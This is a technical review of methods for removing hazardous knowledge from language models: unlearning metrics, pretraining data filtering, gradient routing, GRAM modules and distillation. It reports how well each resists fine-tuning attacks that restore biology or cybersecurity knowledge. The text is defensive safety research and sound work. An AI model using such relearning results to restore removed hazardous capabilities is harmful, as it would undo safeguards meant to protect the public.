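Retraining every unlearned model to see what knowledge returns takes a lot of compute. A shortcut is to measure how far the weights have moved from their original values, on the theory that knowledge is harder to recover when the distance is larger. But random damage also moves the weights a long way, so Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose looking at which weights moved.

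They give each weight two scores. If W is the weight, and x_f and x_r are the typical sizes of its input on the forget set and the retain set, the scores are

F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f.

A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 4 on forgotten texts and 1 on retained ones has an F of 2 and an R of 0.125, so it matters much more for the forgotten texts. Let D be the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG, is

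FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine is near 1 if two lists are large in the same places and near 0 if they are large in different ones. A high FRAG means that unlearning mostly changed weights that the retained texts hardly use. Training can move a weight only when its input is active, so later training on retained texts should leave those changes in place. The argument is weaker if the later training includes forgotten texts, which activate the same inputs.

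Chen and colleagues tested the prediction under that harder condition on 30 models that had unlearned TOFU authors. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they excluded the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

This is a clear improvement, but FRAG mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them. It ranks methods of the second kind, which include most of those in common use, much less precisely. The models also came from only five methods, applied to knowledge about invented authors. Deeb and Roger found this kind of inserted knowledge unusually easy to remove.

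Their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), follows the same principle by setting weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B. The extraction score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of a forgotten answer a model can complete when given the start of that answer.

| Version | Extraction score after unlearning | Extraction score after further training | Utility after unlearning |
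|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| FRP, strongest version | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, with more protection for retained texts | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The first row shows a model that had never seen the authors, a comparison that relearning tests usually lack. The further training included forgotten texts but barely raised this model's score, so the large increases in the other rows must be mostly recovered knowledge. FRP came closest to this baseline, but its strongest version reduced the model's utility by about a third.

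FRP also greatly reduced general ability in a larger model. Chen and colleagues used it to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, then trained the model on harmless texts only. RMU had lowered the WMDP score from 58.3% to 47.9%, but the training raised it again to 55.2%. FRP lowered the score to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after the training. However, FRP also cut the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and 41.7% on WMDP is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

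## Keeping the knowledge out, or in parts that can be removed

Further training barely helped the model that had never seen the TOFU authors, because it had no hidden knowledge of them to recover. This is why researchers compare unlearned models with models that never learned the concept. But behaving like such a model doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical probabilities in both languages.

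The bilingual model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten Korean completely. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. A model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The difference must therefore have come from the starting weights, and better training on outputs would probably not have removed it. One way to avoid the problem is to leave the knowledge out of the original training.

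### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific text.

Their filter had two stages. For the first, they used a large language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 of the biology papers behind the WMDP test. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, and the rest went to a small classifier, which estimated the probability that each was hazardous. The classifier rejected any document with an estimated probability above about 1%.

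The "strong" filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. The "weak" filter did the same with the web documents but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

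| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would give 25% in the first two rows. The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The filtered models still scored 9 to 10 points above chance on it, perhaps because some options revealed the answer or because general knowledge of biology was enough to answer the questions. They scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the options. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't evidence that filtering improves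 a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. A hospital that adapted a filtered model to its own work would therefore be less likely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

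O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. It's about 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on, and anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands. They expect collecting good hazardous text to be harder, which seems plausible for weapons but less so for cybersecurity, where a lot of the material is public.

Another experiment makes filtering look much weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and removed the fifth of the training text most closely related to it. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, their largest filtered model, with about a billion weights, predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The two results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. Predicting every word of an article depends heavily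 on style and common vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while the WMDP questions test knowledge of particular facts.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge during the original training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical texts that the filter had removed. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised the number only to 150,000. The loss on general text barely changed, although gradient ascent can badly damage a finished model. The model's answers to biology questions worsened slightly more than with filtering alone.

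### What a filter misses

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models resist these prompts. It also made them resist prompts that contained 16 solved examples, against which filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking alone. But no combination of defenses worked against someone who both trained the model on hazardous papers and supplied the abstract, so combining filtering with circuit breaking is most useful when people can't change the weights.

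Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, since a harmless article may contain a few hazardous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They tested this on medical knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to about 1/30 of the computation.

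These ratios describe the models before anyone tries to restore the knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's test at a billion weights, token filtering withstood only about twice as much further training as document filtering.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Recognising that a question is medical evidently takes much less knowledge than answering it.

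Every filter still depends on labels, which must be cheap enough to produce for billions of documents. If the filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from that document as it would from any other.

### Deciding where the model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting a model train on everything while controlling which weights each text can change. Ordinarily, every training text changes all the weights. With gradient routing, the developer blocks some of the changes according to the text's label. In the simplest version, a training step on text x changes the weights by

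Δθ = −η · M(x) · ∇L(x),

where η is the step size, ∇L(x) is the slope of the loss, and M(x) is 1 for weights that the text may change and 0 for the others. Texts about the unwanted subject change only a reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, using stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as the forget set. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out of the training data gave the removal that best withstood later training. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, although it made the model somewhat worse at the other stories.

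They attribute this to absorption. Labelled forest stories build up useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so it already predicts the text fairly well. If they raise the probability p of the correct next word from 0.5 to 0.95, the slope of the log-probability with respect to that word's score, 1 − p, falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The rest of the model then has much less error to correct, so it learns little from the story.

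Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled words. In another model, the researchers directed learning about the word "California" into a single number in the running state. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which were not labelled.

A test on virology gave a weaker result. Cloud and colleagues labelled 20 common words related to the subject for a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on hazardous biology papers, so the model needed some repair training before it was usable. After this repair and some training on two of the hazardous papers, the loss on such papers was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. A rise of 0.18 means that the model typically gave each correct token about 17% less probability than before, so the knowledge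 was weaker but not gone.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version in a research programme at Anthropic. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and one attention head in every layer. It treats texts in three ways, depending on their labels:

| Label | Weights the model uses to read the text | Weights the text can change |
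|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

The training in the middle row prepares the model for the deletion by teaching it to handle ordinary texts without the reserved weights. In the last row, the method relies on absorption. The researchers confirmed that unlabelled texts about the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights, even though the training did not force this.

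To measure how much knowledge survived deletion, the researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share of knowledge that survived also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology and medicine.

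A more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights and text from Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject and labels from Wikipedia's own imperfect classifier. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million with the narrow filter, and 92 million with either the broad filter or gradient masking. This resistance to relearning came with a slight loss of general ability, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the computation. The loss explains some of the resistance, since a model with the narrow filter and the same general ability recovered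 in much the same way in the later stages of training.

### GRAM and its switches

Deleting the reserved weights still leaves a developer with only two versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) at the company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a method with a separate switch for each field. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small group of neurons, or module, for each dual-use field to every feed-forward layer. If h is the layer's input, the output is

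core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …,

where each m is 1 if that field is on and 0 if it is off. A virology laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, and the public could use it with the module off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the module always learns from the paper. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen during this step, but in the main experiment it still learned from such texts about half the time. Freezing the core more often separates the fields better but makes the model worse at them when the modules are on. During training on general text, the researchers switched on a random module about a fifth of the time so that the core would work with or without one.

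They compared models by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics that were switched on, and filtering averaged 0.96. In one example, a topic that was switched off scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The ratios for the switched-off topic are fairly high because children's stories have much in common, whatever their topic.

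The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching a module off removed knowledge of its field about as well as filtering did. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations tested, while one GRAM model can provide all 16 combinations by switching its four modules on or off.

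The researchers also tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models further on about half a million tokens from each field. GRAM and filtering resisted this well, but an unlearning method applied to a finished model lost most of its effect. The attack was mild; O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens.

GRAM did best when half of the training data had no labels. The compute ratio for removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as safe. Roland and colleagues say it is an open question what happens when labelling errors aren't random. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual documents, and those may be too different from the labelled ones for the right module to absorb them.

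In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between removed and retained fields widened with size. But the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed fields, and a safety assessment has to include that absolute performance. A simpler method, which trains the core on filtered text and then adds a separate adapter for each field, did about as well in most of the tests. Its main disadvantage was that performance fell when several adapters were on at once.

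GRAM's results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. All the scores measure how well a model predicts text, and the researchers haven't tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from one of GRAM's developers, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as promising for open-weight models. A developer could delete the modules before releasing a model, so that people who downloaded it couldn't turn them back on.

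### Teaching a fresh model

Filtering and GRAM can't help with a model that already exists. For such a model, Lee and colleagues use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce another model's output probabilities. They first apply a standard unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge. They then train a student that starts with random weights on the unlearned model's outputs for ordinary, unlabelled text.

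This helps because the student never receives the old weights. If the unlearned model still contains Korean but its outputs don't show it, nothing in the student's training teaches it Korean. Students took much longer to learn the removed language or arithmetic than the unlearned models did, and some took about as long as a model trained on filtered data.

The student can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. A better teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted relearning better.

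Training a student from scratch costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise, and α says how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = 1, only noise remains. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then restores the general abilities. A larger α gives more resistance but requires more repair. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

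These results come from small models in which the unwanted subject was easy to separate. For the WMDP questions, Lee and colleagues used the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 with α at only 0.25. UNDO made the unlearning more resistant, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. They blame too little repair, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They may well be right, but nobody has shown it at this size.

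### What it costs, and when the developer must decide

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for a training run. The run itself took about 15,600 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-weight model, whereas Eldan and Russinovich needed one or two GPU-hours to unlearn Harry Potter. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, but one who discovers a problem after training has to repeat the whole run to fix it by filtering.

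This makes filtering and GRAM suitable for subjects that a developer can name in advance, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, but not for handling a person's request to remove facts about them from a model that has already been released. Distillation lets a developer choose what to remove later, and it adds little expense for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. For anyone else, 60% of a full training run is still a very large amount of computation for removing one subject.

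According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have said they filter harmful content, but none has published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

### A bias in ordinary text

These methods work less well on a gender stereotype. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents, while a propensity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Their evidence comes from testing models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models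 were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and prompts full of harmful examples still elicited harmful behaviour from them.

A filter can recognise toxic text, but ordinary sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" contain nothing obvious to remove. If the filter deleted only openly sexist pages, the imbalance would remain in all the others. Deleting every sentence about a female nurse would create a new imbalance and teach the model less about nursing.

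Gradient routing has the same difficulty with labels, and absorption could make it worse. If learning about the word "California" also drew in Oregon and Texas, learning about "she" in sentences about nurses might draw in much of what the model knows about pronouns. Deleting that part of the model could then damage its grammar as well as remove the stereotype. This is only a prediction, because none of the experiments with routing or GRAM tried to remove a social bias.

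Distillation avoids sorting the training text, because developers can first correct a finished model with a method such as BiasUnlearn, then train a student model on its outputs. But the student copies whatever preferences the teacher still shows. BiasUnlearn hardly reduced the bias in Llama 3's conversational replies, so a student trained on those replies would probably learn much of the same bias.
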